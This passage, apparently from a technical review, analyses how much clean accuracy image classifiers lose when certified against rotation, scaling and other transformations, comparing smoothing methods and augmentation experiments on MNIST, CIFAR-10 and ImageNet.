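At σ = 0.5, clean accuracy falls from the undefended network's 74.4% to 57% with noise, 54% with the consistency penalty and 46.2% with rotation. By this estimate, about 20 of the 28.2 points lost with rotation would be recovered if the certificate needed no pixel noise, and about 8 have some other cause. For scaling, only about 3 points are not explained by pixel noise. Each figure has a sampling error of about 2 points, and the networks come from three different papers, so the split is approximate. Still, the rotation networks are 11 to 12 points less accurate than the noise-only ones at all three noise levels, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

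Learning to recognise rotated photographs is only one possible cause of this gap. The rotation networks also trained on brightness changes, which the noise-only networks did not. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a network released by Salman and colleagues, but don't say which of the several available for each noise level they used. At σ = 0.5, the clean accuracy of these networks ranged from 57% with noise-only training to 44% with the strongest adversarial training. If Li and colleagues started from one of the less accurate networks, some of the loss was there before any training on rotation.

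The two-pass fine-tuning is not harmful in itself, since the ImageNet networks for translation and brightness used the same number of passes, learning rate and consistency penalty and lost only 1 or 2 points. It may still have been too short for a network that had to learn rotation and keep its tolerance of heavy noise. If so, longer training could raise clean accuracy, but it could also lower it by eroding what the network had learned from upright photographs.

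The blackened corners are another possible cause. If the rotation method also blackens them in unrotated photographs, as its definition of rotation implies, the rotation classifiers lose 21% of every picture and the scaling classifiers don't. Rotation had lower clean accuracy than scaling at all six noise levels on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by 1.6 to 7.0 points. On MNIST, where the corners are empty, the two were level. Missing corners would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if tilted objects were harder to learn than larger or smaller ones.

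The CIFAR-10 results include one comparison in which the noise is constant and the range of angles changes. At σ = 0.05, clean accuracy was 83.2% for the 10-degree classifier and 82.6% for the 30-degree one, a difference of three images. Widening the range therefore barely lowered accuracy, and most of the loss must come from something both classifiers share, such as the noise or the corners. At σ = 0.12, however, the two ranges gave 79.6% and 72.2%, and nothing in the method explains why the range should matter so much more there. Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so one of these networks may simply have trained poorly by chance.

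Noise alone could account for nearly all of the accuracy lost in certifying against scaling on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.12, Salman and colleagues report 81% clean accuracy for a noise-only network, and the scaling classifier had 79% to 80%. The comparison is imperfect because the noise-only network's training recipe normally produces a more accurate undefended model than the one used here, which reached 88.6%.

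Separating the causes would require one network trained on rotations without noise and another trained on noise without rotations, both from the same starting point and with the same recipe. *TSS* includes neither. Its full method for rotation substantially lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet, and pixel noise is probably the main reason, judging by the noise-only figures. The results don't show that recognising rotated photographs reduces accuracy on upright ones.

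### Undefended networks under attack

The ImageNet losses are harder to justify given the undefended network's accuracy under attack. Li and colleagues attacked both kinds of network with up to 100 tries per image. One attack drew parameters evenly from the allowed range, another drew more often from the extremes, and a third improved its draws step by step. The table shows the lowest accuracy under the second and third attacks, which were usually stronger than the first.

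| Guarantee | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Certified model, clean | Certified model, attacked | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, rotation ±30° | 74.4% | 37.0% | 46.2% | 37.8% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, scaling ±30% | 74.4% | 49.8% | 50.8% | 36.4% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±30° | 88.6% | 21.4% | 82.6% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±30% | 88.6% | 51.2% | 79.8% | 67.0% | 58.8% |

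Under scaling attacks on ImageNet, the undefended network was 13 points more accurate than the certified one. Its accuracy under the worst scaling the attacks found for each photograph was about the same as the certified network's accuracy on unaltered photographs. Under rotation attacks, the two networks were equally accurate. Li and colleagues attribute this to two things: a single rotation or scaling is a weak attack, and certification lowers clean accuracy.

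The undefended network might be weaker than these attacks show, but this seems unlikely to change the result for scaling, which has only one parameter to search. The step-by-step attack reduced accuracy to 50.6% with 10 tries and 49.8% with 100. For accuracy to fall another 13 points, many photographs would need to have harmful scaling factors in the narrow gaps between tries. The certified network has a proof for 26.4% of the photographs and the undefended one has none, but the undefended network is the better choice for getting more correct answers under scaling.

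On CIFAR-10, the certified networks were more accurate under attack than the undefended ones, by 48 points for rotation and 16 for scaling, but 6 to 9 points less accurate on clean images. On ImageNet, the certified networks also did better once the attacker could change brightness as well. With scaling and brightness changes of up to 30% each, the certified network was 36.0% accurate and the undefended one 8.8%.

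Li and colleagues also tested the classifiers certified against combined brightness, contrast, translation and blur on standard sets of corrupted images, which cover 19 corruptions such as snow, fog and compression, at the highest severity. The certified classifier averaged 67.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.9% for the undefended one. On ImageNet, the averages were 21.9% and 18.3%. But where the corruption had little effect on the undefended network, the certified classifier was less accurate, as it was on clean images. Its accuracy on brightened images was 71.8% on CIFAR-10 and 35.8% on ImageNet, compared with 82.4% and 56.8% for the undefended network.

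## Whether other smoothing methods show the same losses

The rotation classifiers in *TSS* were trained on both random rotations and pixel noise, so we can't fully separate the effects of the two from their results. Some other smoothing methods leave out the noise or change its form. If noise causes most of the loss, a classifier that votes over rotated copies of an image, with no added noise, should keep nearly all of the undefended network's clean accuracy.

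### The same vote with and without noise

Fischer and colleagues built three defences that take a vote over randomly rotated copies of an image. The heuristic defence does not account for the interpolation error, adds no pixel noise and gives no guarantee. The distributional defence covers the error with an inner vote over noisy versions of each rotated copy. It can bound the error from a sample of images, and the guarantee then holds for a stated share of new images. It can also bound the error separately for each test image, but this only supports an average over the test set. The individual defence computes which originals could have produced the received image and bounds the error for all of them, so its guarantee holds for that image.

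The table shows the heuristic defence against rotations of up to 30 degrees. The attack tried 100 random angles per image and kept those that most misled the undefended network.

| Data set | Undefended, unaltered images | Undefended, attacked images | Heuristic vote, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 73% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 26% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 56% | 76% |

Fischer and colleagues don't report the vote's accuracy on unaltered images, but it is probably at least as high as on attacked ones. The copies are rotated by random angles to either side of the received image's orientation, so more of them end up far from upright if that image is already tilted. On ImageNet, the vote was as accurate on attacked photographs as the undefended network was on unaltered ones, even though the network had no extra training on rotated images. Voting over rotated photographs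 therefore need not lower clean accuracy much.

The vote still can't support a certificate. For 30 images per data set, Fischer and colleagues calculated the radius that the smoothing formula would give if interpolation caused no error, and tried 100 rotations within it. The vote changed for 14 of the 30 CIFAR-10 images and for one ImageNet image. On CIFAR-10, blackening the corners reduced the failures to ten. Replacing each pair of successive rotations with a single rotation by the combined angle eliminated all ten, which shows that interpolation had caused them.

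The next table shows results for the distributional defence, with error bounds estimated from a sample of images. A programming error affected the originally published figures, so the table uses the corrected ones. Accuracy at 0 degrees is the classifier's clean accuracy.

| Data set | Pixel noise σ | Error bound E | Network without voting | Smoothed, 0° | Certified, 10° | Certified, 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
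| MNIST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 98% | 89% | 88% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 56% | 32% | 30% | 25% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.50 | 1.20 | 78% | 74% | 72% | 61% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.95 | 38% | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 1.20 | 38% | 23% | 19% | 9% |

For both versions of ImageNet, Fischer and colleagues estimated the error from ten random rotations per image instead of bounding it over the whole range, so those guarantees formally cover only random attacks.

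On ImageNet, both defences use a ResNet-50 and random angles with a standard deviation of 30 degrees. The heuristic vote got 76% of attacked photographs right, while the distributional defence got at most 30% of unaltered ones right. Most of the difference must come from the steps the distributional defence adds to account for interpolation, including pixel noise, adversarial training to withstand that noise, a Gaussian blur and blackened corners.

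Training accounts for much of the loss. Even without noise or voting, the trained network classified only 38% of photographs correctly, half as many as the undefended network. Blurring the photographs lowered this to 32%. The blur was hard to avoid, because without it the largest interpolation error observed on ImageNet rose from 0.91 to 9.25. Blackening the corners didn't change the trained network's accuracy, but that network was trained on photographs with black corners, so this doesn't show how much an undefended network relies on the corners.

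A stricter inner vote lowers clean accuracy further, which doesn't happen in *TSS*. An inner vote only counts if it proves an l2 radius of at least E. At σ = 0.5, this requires 97.1% agreement for E = 0.95 and 99.2% for E = 1.20. With the same network and noise, the stricter requirement lowered clean accuracy from 30% to 23%. For E = 1.35, even 2,500 unanimous inner votes at σ = 0.5 would prove a radius of only 1.34. Fischer and colleagues used σ = 0.55 in that case, and clean accuracy was 16%. Strict inner votes may also explain the nine-point drop on MNIST, where Li and colleagues found noise of σ = 0.20 harmless.

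Restricted ImageNet uses photographs of the same size as full ImageNet but has only ten broad classes. With the same noise and error bound as the last row of the table, voting lowered accuracy by 4 points on Restricted ImageNet and by 15 on full ImageNet. The two networks were trained on different ranges of angles, but the result fits the idea that noise mainly hides the fine detail that separates similar classes.

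With a separate error bound for each test image, Fischer and colleagues could use weaker noise. Clean accuracy was 93% on MNIST, 35% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it rose to 43% when they reduced the standard deviation of the random rotation angles from 40 degrees to 10 and kept the noise almost unchanged (0.18 instead of 0.20). The rotations therefore also contribute to the loss, at least when the images are noisy too.

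Fischer and colleagues give results for the individual defence only on MNIST and only for attacked images. With rotations of up to 10 degrees, the defence classified 82% of these images correctly and proved that the original had the same label for 81%. On ImageNet, the error bound was around 40, but it would have to be at most 2 to be usable.

### Rotating the original image only once

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *DeformRS*, also randomize the transformation and add no pixel noise, but they do claim a certificate. For rotation, they draw each angle evenly from the range −λ to λ. If the winning class has a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B, the certificate covers angles up to

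λ(p_A − p_B).

With λ = 54 degrees and a vote of 95% to 5%, this is 48.6 degrees.

The certificate of Alfarra and colleagues covers a different attack from the one in *TSS*. Suppose an attacker rotates a photograph by an angle ξ. In *TSS*, the classifier receives the rotated and interpolated photograph and votes over noisy copies of it, without rotating it again. The defences of Fischer and colleagues rotate it again by random angles, so its pixels are interpolated twice. In the method of Alfarra and colleagues, each copy is made from the original photograph in a single rotation by ξ plus a random angle, so the classifier never works from the attacker's rotated photograph. The certificate guarantees that the result of this vote doesn't depend on ξ. It therefore assumes that one rotation can replace two, the same substitution that removed the failures in the test by Fischer and colleagues.

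This fits an attacker who can set the angle in a simulator but can't replace the image itself, so it doesn't cover a rotated photograph that arrives as a file. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that their threat model differs and the figures aren't directly comparable, although their tables list the methods side by side. So their 39% certified accuracy for rotations of up to 10 degrees on ImageNet doesn't show an improvement over the 33% they list for *TSS*.

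The idealized guarantee is much easier to meet, as the case of λ = 180 degrees shows. The random angles then cover the full circle evenly whatever the value of ξ, so the vote can't change and the classifier only has to be accurate.

The results are still useful for estimating clean accuracy. When ξ is zero, the classifier takes a vote over rotated copies of an unaltered image, as any noise-free method would. The table gives certified accuracies, which are lower bounds on clean accuracy.

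| Guarantee | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, ±30° / 10° / 10° | 96.9% | 91.8% | 39.0% |
| Scaling, ±20% / 20% / 15% | 98.7% | 90.3% | 42.8% |
| Translation, up to 5 pixels | 99.2% | 88.8% | 48.2% |

Alfarra and colleagues report no undefended baseline, but their 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 closely matches the undefended one of Fischer and colleagues, which reached 91% and was trained for the same number of passes at the same learning rates. The rotation classifier's clean accuracy is at least 91.8%, so it shows no visible loss. Another CIFAR-10 network, smoothed over all six parameters of an affine transformation (any mix of shifting, turning, scaling and shearing), had a certified accuracy of 91.3% for small combinations of turning and shearing.

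Accuracy was much lower when Alfarra and colleagues moved each pixel by its own random amount, which takes 2,048 random numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. Certified accuracy was about 60% for displacements with a total l2 size of 2 pixels. Like pixel noise, this method alters each pixel independently, but it changes positions instead of brightness.

On ImageNet, however, accuracy was low even without pixel noise. Clean accuracy for translation was about 52% at every width of the random shifts, about 24 points below the usual accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50. Li and colleagues, who also used no pixel noise, lost less than two points when certifying far larger shifts. Alfarra and colleagues believe that poor training of their base network caused the low accuracy.

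The same problem may affect the ImageNet rotation classifiers. Alfarra and colleagues' curves for them stay below 45%, lower than the clean accuracy in *TSS* with heavy noise. But those curves are for λ of 108 degrees or more, so the vote included many photographs lying on their side or nearly upside down. Classifying these is harder than classifying images within the 35-degree range that Li and colleagues trained on, and the results don't show how much each problem lowers accuracy.

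### Noise inside a network that imitates the transformation

*GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to imitate a transformation, even one with no simple formula, such as pixelation. One part of this surrogate network encodes the transformation's parameters, another encodes the image, and a third turns the sum of the two codes into the transformed image. Smoothing adds noise of level σ₁ to the parameters and noise of level σ₂ to every number in the summed code.

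The second kind of noise handles interpolation and anything else that stops two transformations from combining into one. When p_B = 1 − p_A, the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(p_A)/M*, where

M* = √(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²)

and D measures how far the transformation is from being resolvable. If D is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary parameter smoothing. With σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.1 and D = 0.2, the radius is 29% smaller than for a resolvable transformation. Doubling σ₂ reduces this penalty to 11% but makes the copies harder to recognise. A further correction allows for the surrogate's errors in imitating the real transformation.

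The main text of *GSmooth* reports certified accuracy but not the clean accuracy of either the smoothed classifiers or an undefended network. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 65.6% for rotations of up to 10 degrees and 54.3% for scaling of up to 30%, both about five points below *TSS*. For translation it was 82.2%. Accuracy under attack gives a tighter lower bound on clean accuracy than certified accuracy does, at 87.5% for translation, 85.9% for brightness and 68.4% for rotation.

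Rotation's lower figure would fit the noise explanation but is weak evidence for it, because Gaussian blur needs no extra noise and had nearly the same accuracy under attack, 68.1%. An experiment on rotational blur is more informative. With the extra noise (σ₂) at 0.10, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 45.5% and 48.4% as the parameter noise rose from 0.1 to 0.75. With σ₂ at 0.25, it was only 16% to 19%. The labels leave some doubt about which noise is which, but this is the natural reading. Hao and colleagues suggest that stronger noise widens the certificate but may lower clean accuracy.

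### Noise shaped by similar images

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that still adds noise to the pixels, but makes them vary together in the ways they vary among similar images. Ordinary pixel noise looks like static because each pixel varies independently. For a portrait, this method produces copies with a different skin tone, hair or mouth.

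For each image x, the method finds the 500 nearest images in a data set by l2 distance and applies principal component analysis to them. This gives directions u_j, each a pattern of pixel changes, and the variance λ_j of the neighbours along each direction. Each noisy copy is x plus a random amount of every pattern, with standard deviation σ√λ_j. The usual vote over these copies gives a radius r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Because the noise has a different strength in each direction, the certified region is an ellipsoid. It extends r√λ_j along u_j, so it reaches furthest in the directions where the neighbours differ most.

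The main image tests use a network that decides whether the person in a CelebA portrait is smiling. It had 92.0% accuracy without smoothing. Niazi and colleagues count an image as certified if the answer is correct with any positive radius, so certified accuracy in this test is the same as clean accuracy.

At the same σ, ordinary noise is much larger than the shaped noise. On a portrait with 150,528 values, ordinary noise of σ = 0.5 has an l2 size of about 194, compared with about 30 for the shaped noise. Niazi and colleagues therefore also compared noise of equal size. One version spread the noise over all pixels, another spread it evenly over the neighbours' directions, and the full method scaled it by how much the neighbours vary in each direction.

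| Typical l2 size of the noise | All pixels, independent | Neighbours' directions, equal strength | Neighbours' directions, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 30 | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 48 | 60% | 87% | 88% |
| 60 | 47% | 82% | 86% |
| 121 | 45% | 69% | 72% |

These figures come from 100 portraits, so the last two columns differ by only a few images, but the gap between them and independent noise is much too large to be chance. At the bottom of the table, the classifier with independent noise labels nearly every portrait "no smile" and is right for the 45% without one. The accuracy loss therefore depends on the form of the noise as well as its size, and independent noise causes a far larger loss.

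The comparison favours shaped noise, however, because Niazi and colleagues did not train the network on either kind. A network trained on many faces can cope with changes in skin tone, but its training did not include static. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet network, which was trained on noise, kept 67% accuracy among a thousand classes at σ = 0.25, while the smile network gave the same answer for every image at σ = 0.2. The two papers may scale pixel values differently, but training on noise would very probably narrow the gap between shaped noise and static.

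Results on other data were similar. On CelebA-HQ, a set of sharper portraits, the smile classifier had 94.3% accuracy without smoothing, 93% with shaped noise at σ = 0.5 and 86% at σ = 1.0. A network that labels each pixel of a portrait as hair, skin, lips and so on was right for 95.3% of pixels without smoothing. With shaped noise, its certified accuracy was 95.1% at σ = 0.02 and 84.3% at σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions that are also certified to a fixed radius, so clean accuracy may be higher.

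In the ImageNet experiment, Niazi and colleagues added noise to a list of concepts that a network had extracted from each photograph, so the results don't show the effect of pixel noise. Accuracy was 78.6% without smoothing and about 68% with shaped noise at σ between 0.02 and 0.10. The noise is unlikely to have caused this ten-point difference, since the difference was already there at σ = 0.02 and didn't grow as σ rose to 0.10. Stronger noise did reduce accuracy, to 64% at σ = 0.5 and 47% at σ = 1.0.

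The guarantee covers only changes that are mixtures of the neighbours' patterns, which span at most 499 of the image's 150,528 dimensions. Rotating a portrait generally causes changes outside these dimensions, so the method doesn't certify rotation or scaling by any stated amount.

The certified region is also small compared with the differences between real portraits. In units where the 500 neighbours have a variance of 1 in every direction, each neighbour lies about 22 from their average, while the average certified radius at σ = 0.5 was 0.68, about 3% of that distance. The radius is small partly because each vote used only 100 copies, which limits it to 1.5σ. With 100,000 copies the limit would be 3.8σ, which at σ = 0.5 is still less than a tenth of the distance to a neighbour.

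The certificate also requires the noise to keep the shape calculated for the original image. If an attacker changes x to z, a deployed system would look up the neighbours of z and use noise of a different shape. The certificate doesn't cover the answer in that case, because it only shows that the vote at z would be the same with the noise chosen for x. Niazi and colleagues state this condition and cite earlier work by Súkeník and colleagues showing that noise that changes with the input can invalidate a certificate. Niazi and colleagues also prove that the estimated ellipsoid approaches an ideal one as the number of neighbours grows, provided the neighbours stay close, but the certificate still requires the noise chosen for x.

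They also expect the method to suit aligned portraits better than general photographs, where the same object can appear anywhere. Even a small shift can produce a large l2 distance, so the nearest images may show something else.

### Rotating points in space

Classifiers of three-dimensional shapes offer a more direct test. A laser scanner, for example, records an object as a point cloud, a list of coordinates with no pixel grid. Rotating it multiplies each point's coordinates by a matrix, and two turns of 15 degrees about the same axis equal one turn of 30 degrees, apart from rounding. Smoothing can therefore certify rotation by randomizing the angle, without adding noise to the coordinates. *TPC* (2022) extends transformation-specific smoothing to these classifiers. If interpolation causes most of the loss on photographs, certifying rotation about one axis should lower the clean accuracy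 of a well-trained point-cloud classifier very little.

*General Lipschitz* (2023) deals with resolvable transformations of images, so it can't test whether removing pixel noise would help with rotation.

### Does the pattern fit the noise explanation?

The table groups the image results by type of noise. Undefended accuracies for the first two methods come from Fischer and colleagues.

| Method | Noise beyond the transformation | Data set | Undefended | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
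|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues, heuristic, rotation ±30° | None | MNIST | 99% | 99% (attacked images) | No guarantee |
| Same | None | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 85% (attacked images) | No guarantee |
| Same | None | ImageNet | 76% | 76% (attacked images) | No guarantee |
| Alfarra and colleagues, rotation ±10° | None | CIFAR-10 | 91% | At least 91.8% | 91.8%, idealized |
| Alfarra and colleagues, translation, 5 pixels | None | ImageNet | 76% | About 52% | 48.2%, idealized |
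| Fischer and colleagues, distributional, rotation ±30° | Independent, every pixel | MNIST | 99% | 89% | 85% |
| Same | Independent, every pixel | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 32% | 25% |
| Same, E = 1.20 | Independent, every pixel | ImageNet | 76% | 23% | 9% |
| Hao and colleagues, rotation ±10° | Inside a surrogate network | CIFAR-10 | Not in main text | Not in main text | 65.6% |
| Niazi and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | Shaped by similar images | CelebA | 92% | 91% | No named transformation |

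These results support the noise explanation for rotation. Without noise, votes over rotated copies kept most or all of the undefended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and, in the heuristic defence, on ImageNet. Accuracy fell by more than 40 points on both datasets when Fischer and colleagues covered the interpolation error, although noise was only one of the changes they made and the CIFAR-10 networks had different architectures. The 24 points lost in certifying translation on ImageNet show that large losses can have other causes. None of the noise-free methods certifies a rotated photograph as a classifier would receive it, so they don't show that a full rotation certificate could avoid the loss.

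## Experiments on training with transformed images

The results of Li and colleagues don't show how much training on rotated images lowers clean accuracy on its own. Other experiments keep the architecture fixed and change only the training images, which separates the effect of training from the effect of a certificate. Most of these experiments test networks with attacks and don't prove robustness.

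### What a certificate requires of training

Ordinary training usually alters images mildly, by flipping them left to right and cropping them to shift the content or change the frame. Training on random transformations applies a new random rotation or shift to each image at every step. Worst-case training draws several transformations of an image, often ten, and trains the network on the one with the highest loss. The heaviest training regime also adds pixel noise to the transformed images.

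A certificate doesn't require training with transformed images. The smoothing theorems hold for any base classifier, and a verifier can compute bounds for any network it can handle, however it was trained. Balunovic and colleagues certified both defended and undefended networks against geometric transformations. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen and colleagues report certifying networks on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, without any training aimed at geometric robustness. Verifying a network doesn't change it, so it can't lower clean accuracy. If the network is not robust enough, only its certified accuracy will be lower.

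In practice, a smoothed classifier needs a network that can recognise the altered copies of an image it votes on. For translation or brightness, the network is trained on randomly transformed images, and for rotation and scaling by the method of Li and colleagues, pixel noise is added as well. None of these certificates requires worst-case training, although such training may increase the winning class's share of the votes.

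### Rotations and shifts on three datasets

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) compared training regimes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width, and filled the empty space with black. Their strongest attack tried 775 combinations of angle and shift on every image. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under that attack.

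| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% / 26.0% | 92.6% / 2.8% | 76.0% / 31.4% |
| Ordinary, without crops | – | 90.3% / 1.9% | 70.8% / 16.5% |
| Random transformations | 99.5% / 95.8% | 90.0% / 58.9% | 66.0% / 32.9% |
| Worst of ten transformations | 99.5% / 97.3% | 91.3% / 69.2% | 76.1% / 52.8% |
| Norm-bounded attacks (l∞) | 98.7% / 1.2% | 80.2% / 6.0% | – |

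Worst-case training was at least as good as random training on every dataset, apart from a negligible difference in clean accuracy on MNIST. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and did not lower it on ImageNet, where it also raised accuracy under attack by 21 points. Random training lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.0 points on ImageNet. Both regimes use the same rotations and shifts, so a ResNet-50 can evidently learn to handle them without losing accuracy on ordinary photographs.

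Training against l∞ attacks lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12.4 points and barely helped against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, it made the network more vulnerable to them. Robustness to each kind of attack has to be trained separately. In this experiment, training against l∞ attacks lowered clean accuracy much more than training against rotations and shifts did, though the sizes of the two attacks can't be compared on a common scale.

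Smoothing certificates often need training on a wider range than the one they certify, so the accuracy lost by widening the range is also relevant. Engstrom and colleagues also trained on rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to 13%. With worst-case training, clean accuracy fell by a further 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet. With random transformations, it fell by a further 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and was about the same on ImageNet.

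### Black edges and missing crops

Much of the CIFAR-10 loss seems to have little to do with rotation. The network trained on random transformations classified 90.9% of randomly transformed images correctly, but only 90.0% of unaltered ones. If rotated images were simply harder to learn, accuracy should have been higher on the unaltered images. Almost every training image had black edges where the rotation or shift had left a gap. Unaltered test images have no such edges, so they differed from the images the network was trained on.

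In a further experiment, Engstrom and colleagues filled the gaps with a mirror image of the picture's border. Clean accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 90.3% for black filling in the same set of runs and 92.6% for ordinary training. In another, they placed every image on a larger black canvas, so that unaltered images also had black edges and no part of a rotated image fell outside the frame. Ordinary training reached 91.8% and training with random transformations 91.5%. Each change cut the loss to less than half a point.

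For rotation certificates, blackening the corners of every image removes the mismatch but hides whatever the corners showed. The alternative, mirror filling, eliminates the black border that *TSS* relies on.

The measured change in accuracy also depends on the baseline. Random crops raised the undefended network's clean accuracy by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on ImageNet. If the random rotations and shifts replaced these crops instead of adding to them, the fairer comparison is with the network trained without crops. Compared with that network, training with random transformations lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.9 on ImageNet, while worst-case training raised it by 1.0 and 5.3 points.

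Neither explanation accounts for the ImageNet result. Training with random transformations on the black canvas still lowered clean accuracy by 9.0 points, and the network was about 3 points more accurate on transformed photographs than on unaltered ones. The worst-case network trained on the same kind of black-edged, interpolated pictures but, as expected, did better on unaltered photographs than on transformed ones. Some other feature of the random-transformation runs on ImageNet probably lowered their accuracy, so the ten-point loss is poor evidence of how much rotated training images reduce clean accuracy in general.

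Li and colleagues' rotation classifier apparently lost roughly 8 points on ImageNet for reasons other than pixel noise. Training on transformed images may help explain this loss, since Engstrom and colleagues' network lost a similar amount after training on random rotations and shifts without any noise. Training on the hardest of several rotations might recover those points, but Engstrom and colleagues' gain from doing so came without pixel noise and may not carry over.

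### Voting changes the comparison

A smoothed classifier predicts by a vote, so its clean accuracy should be measured with the vote rather than with a single pass through the network. Engstrom and colleagues also measured accuracy with a vote over random copies of each image, rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%. The table shows clean accuracy with one pass and with the vote.

| Training | CIFAR-10, one pass | CIFAR-10, vote | ImageNet, one pass | ImageNet, vote |
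|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 80.4% | 76.0% | 73.2% |
| Random transformations | 90.0% | 92.7% | 66.0% | 72.4% |
| Worst of ten transformations | 91.3% | 93.4% | 76.1% | 74.9% |

On CIFAR-10, voting without suitable training lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. After training on transformed images, the vote was as accurate as the undefended network or slightly better. Voting may have helped these networks so much because the copies in the vote resemble the training images, including their black edges. On ImageNet, the best combination for a vote lost 1.0 point.

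These votes have no certificate because they don't account for the interpolation error. They do show how much accuracy is lost to training and voting together when there is no pixel noise. On both datasets, the loss is far below the 6.0 and 28.2 points that Li and colleagues measured for certified rotation. They certified a range of 30 degrees, so their vote covered wider rotations, but no shifts.

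### Penalising different answers

The consistency penalty that Li and colleagues used may also reduce clean accuracy. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) tested similar penalties without pixel noise in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. One version penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's class probabilities for an image and for a transformed copy, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

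They trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and averaged five runs of each method. The rotations and shifts had nearly the same limits as in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, and the attack again tried 775 combinations. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack.

| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
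| Ordinary (flips and small shifts) | 95.5% / 18.9% | 92.1% / 9.5% |
| Random transformations | 94.0% / 82.6% | 89.9% / 58.3% |
| Random transformations and KL penalty | 96.2% / 90.9% | 89.5% / 73.2% |
| Worst of ten | 96.0% / 90.4% | 91.8% / 71.2% |
| Worst of ten and KL penalty | 96.1% / 92.7% | 90.4% / 77.5% |

On SVHN, adding a penalty turned a 1.5-point loss of clean accuracy into a 0.7-point gain. The penalty also gave the network unaltered images to compare with the transformed ones, which would help if unfamiliar black edges had caused the loss. On CIFAR-10, the penalty made the network considerably more robust but lowered clean accuracy by a further 0.5 points with random transformations and 1.4 points with worst-case training.

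In four of five matched pairs of runs on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was higher when the network learned the labels from transformed images than when it learned them from the original images and transformed copies appeared only in the penalty. The average gain over all five pairs was 0.8 points. The original images in these runs were flipped but not shifted, so the networks that learned labels from them did not get the benefit of crops.

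Yang and colleagues chose the penalty's weight on CIFAR-10 by accuracy under attack on the test images, so a lighter penalty might have kept more clean accuracy. Even so, the largest loss in their main results was 4.3 points. The certified rotation classifier of Li and colleagues lost 6.0 points on CIFAR-10, measured against a weak undefended network. Rotated training images and a penalty could therefore account for part of that loss, and possibly most of it. However, the noise-level experiments suggest that noise also matters, since clean accuracy fell by about ten points as σ rose from 0.05 to 0.12. At the lowest noise level, noise may reduce clean accuracy by about as much as the rotated images and penalty do.

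### Twenty-four transformations at once

Training on many kinds of transformation might reduce clean accuracy more than training on rotations alone. In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang tested this on ImageNet with 24 transformations, including rotation, scaling, random noise, blur, brightness changes and simulated fog and snow. At each training step, they applied one randomly chosen transformation, with random settings, to each image.

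The resulting ResNet-50 had a mean accuracy of 50.0% under attack, compared with 21.4% for the baseline. These figures are averages over 24 attacks, each of which used one transformation and kept the most harmful of 50 random settings. An attacker who could choose among the transformations would do more damage. Clean accuracy rose from 68.4% to 71.8%.

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that the training doesn't degrade clean accuracy, but their baseline was trained without any augmentation, even the usual flips and crops. In the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, crops alone added 5.2 points to a ResNet-50's accuracy. A similar gain here would put an ordinarily trained baseline at about 73.6%, about 2 points above the robust network. This estimate mixes two training recipes, so the loss could be nearer zero or nearer four points. Even four points would be a small loss for a network that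 handles two dozen transformations, and much smaller than the ten points lost to rotations and shifts in Engstrom and colleagues' random-transformation runs.

Training on a single transformation gave more protection in most cases than training on all 24. Networks trained on one geometric transformation gained 27.8 points on average against attacks with that transformation, while the network trained on all 24 gained 21.0 against geometric attacks. For brightness and contrast, the gains were 26.8 points with specialised training and 22.1 with training on all 24. For random noise, the network trained on all 24 gained slightly more, 38.1 points compared with 37.3.

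Robustness to one transformation carried over to similar ones but rarely to different ones. On ImageNet, training on a geometric transformation raised accuracy under other geometric attacks by 10 points on average. Under brightness and contrast attacks, it lowered accuracy by 2 points, and training on blur lowered it by 6. A network trained for a rotation certificate may therefore become more vulnerable to other transformations, and neither its clean accuracy nor its certificate would show this.

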